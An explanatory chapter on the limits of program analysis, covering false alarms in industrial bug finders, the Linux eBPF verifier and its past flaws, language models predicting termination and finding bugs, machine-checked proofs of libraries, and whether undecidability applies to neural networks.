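The analyser gives a warning for about 58 functions, but only 8 are faulty, so its precision is about 14 per cent. Precision is low even though the analyser gives no warning for 95 per cent of the clean functions, because there are 99 times as many clean functions as faulty ones.

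People use "false alarm rate" for both the share of clean functions that get a warning (5 per cent here) and the share of warnings that are false (86 per cent here). The percentages in the rest of this section are shares of warnings.

An analyser with 14 per cent precision can still save a lot of work. A reviewer has to read about 100 functions chosen at random to find a faulty one, but only about seven functions that have warnings.

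Precision depends on how common faults are. If 100 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the same analyser would give 80 correct warnings and 45 false ones, a precision of 64 per cent. Precision is therefore likely to be higher on newly written code than on code that has already been tested. If programmers fix the eight faults in the original example and run the analyser on the same code again, it produces about 50 warnings, all false.

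### When developers stopped reading

Coverity, a company that began selling a bug finder in 2002, had about 700 customers when its engineers described their experience in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010). They had deliberately made the tool unsound, letting it skip code that caused too many false alarms, and in extreme cases whole files. Even so, once more than 30 per cent of warnings were false, users could easily start to ignore the tool and overlook real faults among the false ones. Users who had lost trust in it also dismissed correct warnings about complicated faults, which lowered their trust further.

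Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20 per cent for its established checks. To meet that target in the example above, an analyser that finds eight faults could give no more than two false alarms across the 990 clean functions.

Customers rejected some correct warnings too. When the tool reported writes beyond the end of an array, one programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard lets programs write one slot past the end. For many years Coverity left out checks for errors between tasks that run at the same time, because these errors were hard to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find. Better analysis could also cause complaints. One company fixed about half of the 2,400 errors that one version reported, then upgraded to a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager in charge was furious that the tool had undone his team's progress and that the old version had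 missed so much.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an "effective false positive" as any warning that a developer sees and does nothing about, even if the fault is real. Google's team received about one complaint a week that one of its checks, for a function that formats text, was wrong. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team reworded the message.

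In one week of May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. They filed bug reports for 44 per cent of the warnings but fixed only 16 per cent. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix. Google later allowed no effective false positives from checks in the compiler, where a warning could stop a developer's work. It allowed up to 10 per cent from checks during code review, when colleagues examine a change before it joins the main program.

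At Facebook, whether programmers fixed a warning depended heavily on when they received it. Engineers first ran the company's analyser, Infer, every night on the whole Facebook app for Android and assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to the programmers they thought best able to deal with them. The programmers fixed almost none, though the engineers believed that fewer than 20 per cent were false. When Infer instead commented on each change during code review, programmers fixed over 70 per cent of its warnings, although the analysis and its share of false alarms had not changed. The programmers explained that the nightly list made them drop one problem and recall another, whereas a warning during review concerned work they already had in mind.

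A Google survey fits this account and the arithmetic. Developers considered 74 per cent of errors real problems when they met them while compiling, and 21 per cent when the same kinds of error were found in code already merged into the main program. Google's engineers attributed the difference to testing and review, which had already removed most of the serious faults from the merged code.

### Tests on known faults

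None of these companies could say how many faults their tools missed, because nobody knows how many faults a large program contains. Facebook's engineers counted only the missed faults that were found in other ways, such as through reports from outsiders. They had seen about 11 such misses for Zoncolan, their security analyser, which had found 43.3 per cent of the severe security bugs they knew of.

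Researchers get round this by testing tools on known bugs. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, used 112 bugs that the makers of a benchmark had put back into newer versions of seven C and C++ programs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, collected 320 known vulnerabilities from public databases. *QLCoder* (2025) tested CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, on 130 known vulnerabilities to compare it with a rival tool. Habib and Pradel (2018) used 594 Java bugs, not only security flaws.

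| Study | Tools | Known faults missed | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and Pradel | Three for Java, counted together | 567 of 594 | Not measured |
| Hassler and colleagues | CodeQL, one of five tested | 81 of 112 | Not measured |
| *QLCoder* | CodeQL | 80% of 130 | 94.5% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six for Rust, counted separately | 301 to 319 of 320 | 1,091 of 1,401 |

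In every row, the tools missed most of the faults. The languages and kinds of fault differ too much for the rows to show whether tools have improved since 2018. The tools probably do somewhat better in daily use, because the databases contain only faults that got into released software, not those that programmers fixed earlier after an analyser's warning. CodeQL's result also comes from *QLCoder*, a paper presenting a competing tool. That tool writes a separate query for each known vulnerability, whereas CodeQL's own queries cover broad classes of fault.

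Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms on 25 popular Rust projects. All eight warnings about division by zero were false. The verifier Prusti had the lowest share of false alarms (3 of 20 warnings), but it crashed or hung on 296 of 320 vulnerable programs.

Using several kinds of tool helps somewhat. Hassler and colleagues also tested 13 fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. The fuzzers and the static analysers found almost entirely different bugs, but no tool of either kind found most of the 112 bugs.

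Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) set a harder test in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They took 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects and ran CodeQL, Infer and another analyser, Semgrep, in seven configurations. They treated any warning in the files that the repair changed as classifying the code as vulnerable. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen vulnerable version got more warnings than a randomly chosen repaired one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the seven configurations scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

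The tools' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 only if both are perfect, ran from 0.066 to 0.478. On a set that is half vulnerable and half repaired, a tool that warned about every version would score 0.67, so a higher F1 here may only mean that a tool gives more warnings. Newer releases of CodeQL scored more than twice as high as the oldest one, but their warnings on repaired versions rose almost as fast as those on vulnerable ones.

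This result shows that a warning in a file is very weak evidence for the particular vulnerability that somebody later found there. In HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, CodeQL warned about the same line before and after a repair that left that line alone. The scoring counted the first warning as correct and the second as a false alarm, though neither had anything to do with the vulnerability. The result doesn't show that the tools find faults no better than guessing. A repaired file differs from the vulnerable one by a single fix and may contain other real faults, and the test counts a correct warning about one of those as an error.

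Most published analysers have not been measured even this thoroughly. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, counted 182 papers that showed a tool could find vulnerabilities but gave no statistic beyond the number found. Only 43 papers reported precision and 39 reported recall.

### An analyser that guards the Linux kernel

A bug finder that misses a fault leaves its users no worse off, unless they take the lack of a warning as proof that the code has no faults. A fault missed by Linux's verifier is more serious, because a faulty extension inside the kernel could read or alter anything on the machine. These extensions run on a system called eBPF, which people use to filter network traffic and measure performance, among other things.

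The verifier follows the routes through a program from its first instruction. It records whether each register, a slot that holds one value, contains a number or a memory address. For numbers, it also records the lowest and highest possible values and any binary digits that are certain. It rejects the program if there is any route on which the program might use memory outside its permitted areas, use a register before setting it, or fail to stop. eBPF defines the result of dividing by zero as 0, so the verifier doesn't have to rule it out.

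When the verifier reaches an instruction with a description covered by one it has already approved there, it doesn't follow that route again. Otherwise, it follows an ordinary loop one pass at a time. If it processes a million instructions without finishing, it rejects the program.

So a safe program can fail because it takes too long to check, and others fail because the descriptions are too coarse. Suppose a program has a 64-byte area of memory and two numbers from outside, `x` and `n`, neither of them negative:

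```
if x + n <= 64:
    read_bytes(start=x, count=n)
```

The read always stays within the area, but the verifier rejects the program. It keeps separate ranges for `x`, for `n` and for their sum, and the test narrows only the range of the sum, so its range for `x` still includes values as large as a million. The programmer can get the program accepted by also testing that `x` and `n` are each at most 32, but then the program rejects some harmless requests, such as 10 bytes starting at position 40.

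Programmers usually write these programs in C, and an optimising compiler can undo such efforts. It may rearrange the code so that the program tests a value in one register and uses it from another, and the verifier sometimes fails to detect that both registers hold the same value.

The verifier has also passed unsafe programs. In 2017 Jann Horn of Google found an error in its rule for an instruction that puts a 32-bit number into a 64-bit register. If all 32 digits were ones, the verifier treated the other half of the register as ones too, which represents −1. The processor actually filled that half with zeros, which represents 4,294,967,295.

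An attacker could then write a program that loaded this number and compared it with −1. The verifier treated the two as always equal, so it never checked the branch for unequal values. On the real machine they were never equal, so the processor always took the unchecked branch, which could contain any code. This let an ordinary user take control of the whole computer. The verifier's rule broke the condition from the previous section because its description of the register left out the value the register actually held.

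In 2020 and 2021 the security researcher Manfred Paul reported two more errors of this kind, both in how the verifier calculates ranges for 32-bit operations. Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default, so an error in the verifier no longer lets every user attack the machine.

The verifier has also failed without any mistake in its rules. Modern processors guess which branch a program will take and start on it early, then discard the results if the guess was wrong. In 2018 researchers showed that an attacker can recover secret data from the traces this early work leaves. One of their demonstrations of this attack, called Spectre, used eBPF. The verifier had correctly established that the program would never read outside its memory, assuming that the processor executes only the branches the program actually takes. Linux's developers have since extended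 the verifier to account for wrong guesses.

Researchers have started to prove parts of the verifier correct. In 2023 Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues at Rutgers University translated its range calculations from the kernel's source code into logical formulas, then used an automatic solver to look for any value that could actually occur but fell outside the calculated range. They checked 16 versions of the kernel, found new errors in older ones, and proved the range calculations of the latest of them sound. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier, such as its decisions to stop following a route.

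Hao Sun and Zhendong Su (2024) tested the whole verifier instead. They took programs it had approved, recorded values from real runs, and added checks to see whether the verifier's description had left those values out. In a month they found 15 previously unknown errors, two of which an attacker could use to gain control of the machine. Many more remained. Language models later found over 100 bugs in the verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (discussed in the next section).

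Even a perfect verifier would not be enough to make eBPF safe. The kernel translates each approved program into processor instructions, and the program calls kernel functions. The translator and these functions are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verifier's guarantee to hold.

### Which errors the theorem forces

To judge the effect of Rice's theorem, it makes more sense to ask which kinds of error would remain if developers fixed every mistake in their analyser and gave it unlimited time. Asking whether the theorem caused one particular false alarm makes little sense, because the theorem doesn't identify which programs an analyser must get wrong, and developers can repair any single error by adding a special case.

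The misses in the Rust study had three causes. Better engineering could reduce all of them and prevent most of the misses. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 42 per cent of the misses to kinds of fault that the tool was not built to detect, and another 42 per cent to crashes and hangs, often because the tool relied on a different version of the Rust compiler. The other 16 per cent involved features of Rust that the tools handled wrongly.

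Ordinary mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, because an analyser that skips code gives fewer warnings. An error in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, every run of Semgrep reported success, but in 79 per cent of cases its logs recorded that it had failed to read some of the code or had run out of time.

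Analysers also make errors when they reach a limit on how much work they can do. With a higher limit, the eBPF verifier would accept some of the programs it now rejects after processing a million instructions. But as `rebel` showed, an always-correct checker can need about as long as the program itself takes to run, so some programs will exceed any practical limit.

False alarms from coarse descriptions are closer to the errors that the theorem makes unavoidable. About a third of those in the Rust study came from ranges that were too wide. In one case, an analyser warned that a counter might grow too large for its number format. The counter marked a position in a list, so this could happen only if the list took up about 64 gigabytes of memory. A tool that connected the counter with the length of the list would not have given the warning, unless it allowed for a machine with that much memory.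 Each improvement like this removes some false alarms, but every useful vocabulary remains imprecise for infinitely many programs.

Even a careful developer may have an analyser ignore `exec`, because the text that `exec` runs can be any program, and knowing exactly what it might do would require solving the halting problem. The developer can have the analyser assume the worst and give false alarms, or assume that nothing happens and miss faults. Extra engineering can narrow down the possible texts in many programs, but no analyser can avoid both false alarms and missed faults in all programs.

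## Can language models predict or prove what programs do?

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, including code, to produce more text. When it analyses a program, it can go beyond a fixed vocabulary, such as ranges or types, by using variable names and comments, and it can often infer what the programmer was trying to do. People now ask such models to predict whether a program stops, find its bugs, and prove that it has none. The usefulness of an answer depends largely on how easily somebody else can check it.

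### A model has its own `contrary`

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure that uses them to turn one text into another. A computer can carry out this procedure, so the model is an algorithm, and we can write the usual program against it:

```
def stubborn():
    while ask_model(stubborn) == "it stops":
        pass
```

Here `ask_model` runs the model on a program's text and returns its answer. As with `contrary`, either definite answer is wrong, even if the model describes the trick perfectly. The model can avoid an error only by answering "don't know" or never answering.

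The complete text of `stubborn` includes the model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. That is much more than a model can read at once, so a real model would probably fail to give a proper answer about this program.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, but the earlier argument about coin flips still applies. Further training doesn't help either, because the new weights make a new algorithm, which has its own version of `stubborn`.

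The theorem doesn't cover the finitely many programs that are short enough for a model to read, although these include the Goldbach program. Only experiments can show how often a model is right about ordinary programs.

### Proving that a loop ends

Conventional termination provers often look for a ranking function, which calculates a whole number from the variables' current values. The number must be zero or more whenever the loop starts a pass, and every pass must lower it. A whole number can't keep falling without going below zero, so the loop must end. In the writer's program, `days` is itself a ranking function, because the loop starts a pass only if `days` is at least 7, and each pass subtracts 7.

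A prover can find this function by assuming that the number has the form a × `days` + b × `weeks` + c and looking for suitable values of a, b and c. Each pass lowers `days` by 7 and raises `weeks` by 1, so the number falls by 7a − b, which must be at least 1. The number must also be zero or more whenever `days` is at least 7 and `weeks` is at least 0. Programs called constraint solvers can quickly find values that meet conditions like these. The values a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 meet both conditions.

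Some loops need more than one number:

```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = read_whole_number()
```

Whenever `y` runs out, the user can type a new value as large as they like, so nobody can calculate in advance how many passes are left. A prover can instead compare the pairs (`x`, `y`) the way a dictionary orders words, looking at `y` only when the `x` values are equal. Every pass moves the pair earlier in this order. `x` can fall only finitely many times, and `y` can fall only finitely many times between those falls, so the loop ends.

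If a loop always ends and reads no input while it runs, it has at least one ranking function, the number of passes remaining. But calculating that number may be as hard as running the program, and a prover can find only the kinds of ranking function it searches for.

To prove that a program can run forever, a tool can look for a closed set of situations, as the Busy Beaver collaborators did:

```
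while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

If `x` starts odd, it stays odd, so it never equals 0. The set of odd numbers is therefore a certificate that this loop doesn't always end.

### Ten votes on 2,328 programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on all 2,328 C programs in the termination category of the 2025 SV-COMP, the competition whose scoring system the first section described. About two-thirds of the programs stop on every input. The models received the same instructions and no special training for the task.

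Under the contest's usual scoring, a correct "always stops" earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 32. A correct "can run forever" earned 1 point, but only with a valid certificate, which was a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. UAutomizer, a conventional verifier that came second in the 2025 contest, checked the certificates.

Despite these penalties, the models rarely answered "unknown" unprompted. GPT-5 did so 0.5 per cent of the time. Sultan and colleagues therefore drew ten answers from each model on each program, accepted a verdict only if every definite answer agreed, and counted any disagreement as "unknown".

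| Model | Score with the vote | Programs on which the vote gave "unknown" | Correct "can run forever" verdicts with a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the contest, behind a conventional tool called PROTON. The vote helped the weaker models most, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546.

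The vote works because many errors are inconsistent. Suppose a model gives the wrong verdict on some program 70 per cent of the time. If its answers are independent, all ten will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, and nearly every vote will end in "unknown". But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake will pass the vote.

The models were good at predicting and much worse at proving. Nearly 60 per cent of GPT-5's correct verdicts that a program can run forever came without a valid certificate. The failed certificates were all well-formed graphs, but the validator rejected what they described. Some may still have been valid, because the competition uses several validators and the study used only one.

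The scoring hides part of this weakness because a model earned its 2 points for "always stops" without supplying a ranking function or any other evidence. Most of the available points therefore went to unproved predictions. PROTON doesn't prove all of its answers either. It proves that a program can run forever by finding a loop state that recurs, but for termination it falls back on what Sultan and colleagues call high-confidence checks.

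On short programs, the models did much better at giving evidence. Sultan and colleagues asked for the exact condition on the inputs that makes each of 40 programs run forever. For the loop that subtracts 2, the correct condition is "`x` is odd or negative". The loop does run forever whenever `x` is odd, but the answer "`x` is odd" would count as wrong because it leaves out −2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87 per cent of the time, and a valid graph for the same programs 80 per cent of the time. On 40 programs with products and squares in their conditions, it was right 77 per cent of the time.

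The high scores probably don't carry over to large software. All the models' scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several tasks at once. The contest's programs and their correct verdicts are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Renaming the functions and variables didn't change the results, which is some evidence against simple memorisation, but Sultan and colleagues left more thorough rewriting for later work. The comparison with conventional tools also didn't equalise computation, since the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program and the models gave ten separate answers.

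### Looking for broken rules

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the best conventional tools on termination but found almost nothing in a harder test. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared four ways of using them to find logic bugs. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it is supposed to follow, often one that the programmers never wrote down. The bug may never crash the program, so a tool that looks only for crashes can miss it.

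The test used 21 known bugs, nine in the database SQLite and the others in libraries for images and compression. Help Net Security reports that the model received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. It succeeded if an input made the faulty program behave differently from the repaired one. In some trials the researchers also supplied the rule that the bug breaks.

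| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model reads the code and tests its guesses | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs, in which the model argues in prose that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, in which a tool reasons about unknown inputs as algebraic symbols | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

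When the model was given the rule the code was meant to follow, it could nearly always find where the code broke it, but without the rule it missed about half the bugs. The hard part was therefore working out the specification. Established techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution added little.

The models have improved quickly. Using code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may be memory. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the twelve bugs that at least one model recalled, but only five of the other nine. Sonnet 4.5 found none of those nine and Opus 4.5 found one, so the models also improved on unfamiliar bugs, though nine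 is a small sample.

The models also found new bugs, some of them in other analysers. Using informal proofs, they found more than 100 in the eBPF verifier and several dozen in the Rust compiler. One of the Rust bugs let a program with no `unsafe` blocks use memory after giving it up, which the type checker is supposed to prevent. In code review, they found a way to make Caliptra, a security chip design, run firmware that it had not verified.

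This test measured how many known bugs the models found but not how many false alarms they raised, since wrong inputs were not penalised.

### What 90.8 per cent leaves out

Anthropic's 2026 scans of open-source software give some evidence about false alarms. By May, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 to be real, a precision of 90.8 per cent. The conventional tools described in the previous section had far lower precision when tested on known vulnerabilities.

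Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports an objection from Echo, a company that sells software security, that the firms probably didn't receive a random sample, so the figure may describe only the most convincing candidates. Anthropic had not published how accurate the other 21,119 candidates were. The overall precision would be 7.5 per cent if all of those were false and 99 per cent if all were real. Both extremes are unlikely, but the reviewed cases alone can't establish the overall precision.

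The count of 23,019 also includes some very tentative findings. On its tracking page, Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, before anyone has reviewed it. Low precision across all candidates wouldn't necessarily mean that maintainers received many false reports, because Anthropic notifies a project only after validating a finding. By May, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they received.

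Individual projects had very different experiences. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare's team considered its false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities and rejected four. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

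Part of the difference may come from how rare real faults were. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* explains that curl's developers had already used other AI tools to remove two or three hundred bugs, so few real ones may have been left to find. Stenberg considers AI-based analysers much better than traditional ones at finding security flaws.

The model was worse at judging how serious its findings were. It rated eight of the 27 findings that received an official identifier as critical, and independent scoring confirmed one of those ratings. For example, only someone who already held a privileged internal credential could exploit the flaw in Temporal Server, so the maintainers rated it as low severity. An attacker's chance of having such a credential depends on how people install and run the software, which source code rarely records.

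### Why a wrong guess does no harm to a proof

A model's claim that a program never crashes needs a proof. Models are unreliable at writing proofs, but this matters less because a separate program can check each step.

Take the repaired version of the writer's program, which caps the day number at 363. We want to prove that `left` is never zero. A model might propose that at the start of every pass through the loop, `days` is at least 0 and `days + 7 × weeks` is at most 363. Checking this takes three steps:

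- The claim is true before the first pass, because `weeks` is 0 and `days` lies between 0 and 363.
- A pass keeps it true. The pass happens only if `days` is at least 7, so `days` stays at or above 0. It subtracts 7 from `days` and adds 1 to `weeks`, so the sum doesn't change.
- When the loop ends, 7 × `weeks` is at most 363. `weeks` is therefore at most 51, and `left` is at least 1.

The check doesn't depend on how the model came up with the claim. Suppose the model had proposed just "`weeks` is at most 51". That is also true at every pass, but it fails the second step. The claim allows `weeks` to be 51 when `days` is 7, and in that case it holds before the pass and fails after it. The checker rejects the attempt, and the model can try again. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't make the checker accept an unsafe program.

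None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, which concerns methods that must give the right answer for every program. A model may find a proof for one program and fail on another, either because the second program is faulty or because its proof is too hard to find. For any sound checker, there are also safe programs like `defiant` for which it would accept no proof, however good the model is.

Finding proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years for CompCert, a C compiler, and about 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system. The work required has since fallen sharply, at least for some tasks. Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher and her colleagues used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar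 project had earlier taken three specialists five months.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest effort of this kind so far began with tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continually runs open-source libraries on automatically generated inputs. Each library has one or more fuzz tests, which are small programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library's functions.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to turn fuzz tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. For each fuzz test, Claude wrote a specification that covered every input up to a size limit, instead of only the inputs tried, and then wrote a proof for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

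The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to hold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 fuzz tests, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. The number of such inputs is finite but has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all.

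OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 processor instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. No person could read all of this, but nobody needs to because Rocq checks the proofs.

Some proofs failed because the program was faulty. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, fixed them, and wrote proofs for the fixed programs. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A fuzzer could run for years without producing such an input, whereas a proof must cover every input. Another bug was in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

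These proofs are about the instructions that the compiler produced, so unlike the source-code analyses in earlier sections, they don't require trusting the compiler. A proof about C code doesn't guarantee what the machine will do if the compiler translates the code wrongly.

But the guarantee covers only those instructions. Most laptops and servers don't have RISC-V processors, so their copies of the same libraries use different instructions, and a bug in another compiler could still break them. The method also handles only programs that run a single task and contain all the library code they use. Functions that no fuzz test calls remain unproved. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of finished proofs to lower the cost of verifying critical components.

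A program that never crashes can still fail to do its job. A compression library that replaced every file with an empty one would exit normally on every input. For one component, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude went further and proved that the code follows the published standard for the zlib format. That proof depended on someone having already written the standard, and most software has nothing comparable.

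### What the proof takes for granted

These proofs rely on the checker, the specification and the model of the machine being correct. For example, nobody in the 123-library project proved that the model of Linux and RISC-V matches real computers. The Spectre attack exploited behaviour of real processors that an otherwise correct analysis had left out.

The checker is the best-protected part. Lean, another proof assistant, leaves the final check to a small piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of this kernel in several programming languages, so that an error in one is unlikely to recur in another. Still, Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the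 Collatz conjecture, but gives no details.

A clearer failure occurred in software that a proof relied on. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend spent trying to break it with a Claude agent. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

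The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum using 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data than that into them. An attacker could trigger the fault with a 156-byte ZIP file that falsely gives the size of its compressed data as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes.

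The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime works, so the fault did not invalidate them. But it affected every version of Lean 4 released until then, and therefore any verified program that used the faulty function. Anthropic and Theorem's method should be less exposed to this kind of failure, because the program contains all its supporting code and the proof covers that code too. The proof still does not cover the operating system or the processor.

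The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. It crashed on a file whose stated size was several exabytes because it tried to reserve that much memory. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 had similarly found bugs in the unverified code that reads the source program but none in the verified optimisation steps.

A specification can also be too weak. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would still hold if both functions left the data unchanged. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format that rule this out. Worse, a specification can be true of every program because it covers no inputs. A checker will accept a proof that "every input longer than five bytes and shorter than three is handled correctly", because no such input exists.

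Mathematicians can often guard against this by comparing statements. When Claude produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Lean's standard mathematical library. Most programs have no agreed statement to compare with, so someone has to write one.

Models can do some of this work too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean. It judged Claude's specifications arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems, but the specifications for only 81.3 per cent also passed the benchmark's own check. Whether the specifications for the other 17.5 per cent are right depends on whose reading of the problem one accepts. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications and proofs with almost no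 human work. The system produced over 1,200 checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that leaving specifications to AI can give developers a false sense of security. A model that misunderstands what a program is for can write the wrong specification and then a valid proof that the program meets it. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests still found defects in the code afterwards. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but lean-zip's faults are of the same kind.

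Writing a precise specification can still expose mistakes before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule to ensure that users of a blockchain, a shared ledger of payments, can always pay their fees. While trying to prove that the rule worked, the company's engineers found a fault in the design, which was still only a document. Their first proof was about a simplified model of the checks, so they later had to prove that the actual C++ function behaves the same way as the model.

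People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they want. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that most of the human work went into reviewing statements and definitions over dozens of rounds, although the whole project took one to two times as long as writing the accompanying paper. This review is easy for a theorem of a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol it can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean.

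## Do the same limits apply to neural networks and AI agents?

Language models can help prove things about other programs, but people also want guarantees about the models themselves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of weights set by training. Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to it, because the theorem concerns languages that can express every computation, and many networks can express far fewer.

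Whether the same limits apply depends mostly on how much memory the system has. The table covers simple questions, such as whether any input leads to a forbidden output. A feed-forward network processes its input in a single pass. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers as it goes. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can use every part of the input at once.

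| System | Can an algorithm always give the right answer? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network with inputs of a fixed size | Yes | Too many inputs to try |
| Recurrent network with rounded numbers | Yes | Too many internal states |
| Simplified transformer with inputs of any length | Yes | The shortest bad input may be astronomically long |
| Recurrent network with unlimited precision | No | Rice's theorem |
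| Language model or agent with unlimited working memory | No | Rice's theorem |

### A logic puzzle inside a network

A feed-forward network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, and applies a simple rule to the total. The usual rule, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is called "on" if its total is positive and "off" otherwise.

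Such a network always finishes after the same number of operations. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the network's input has L bits, we can decide whether the network has a property by running it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. But even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible inputs, which is too many to test.

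A cleverer method can avoid trying them all, but probably not for every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver for ReLU networks and proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete (reported in Großmann, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). Anyone who has found a bad input can therefore quickly show that it is bad, but no known method is always fast at finding one. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

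One of those problems is to find a guest list that obeys a set of rules. Suppose that Ann or Ben must come to dinner, but not both. We can turn this into a network with two inputs, `a` and `b`, each between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the guest comes. The network's output is the sum of these lines:

```
a - max(0, 2*a - 1)
b - max(0, 2*b - 1)
max(0, 1 - a - b)
max(0, a + b - 1)
```

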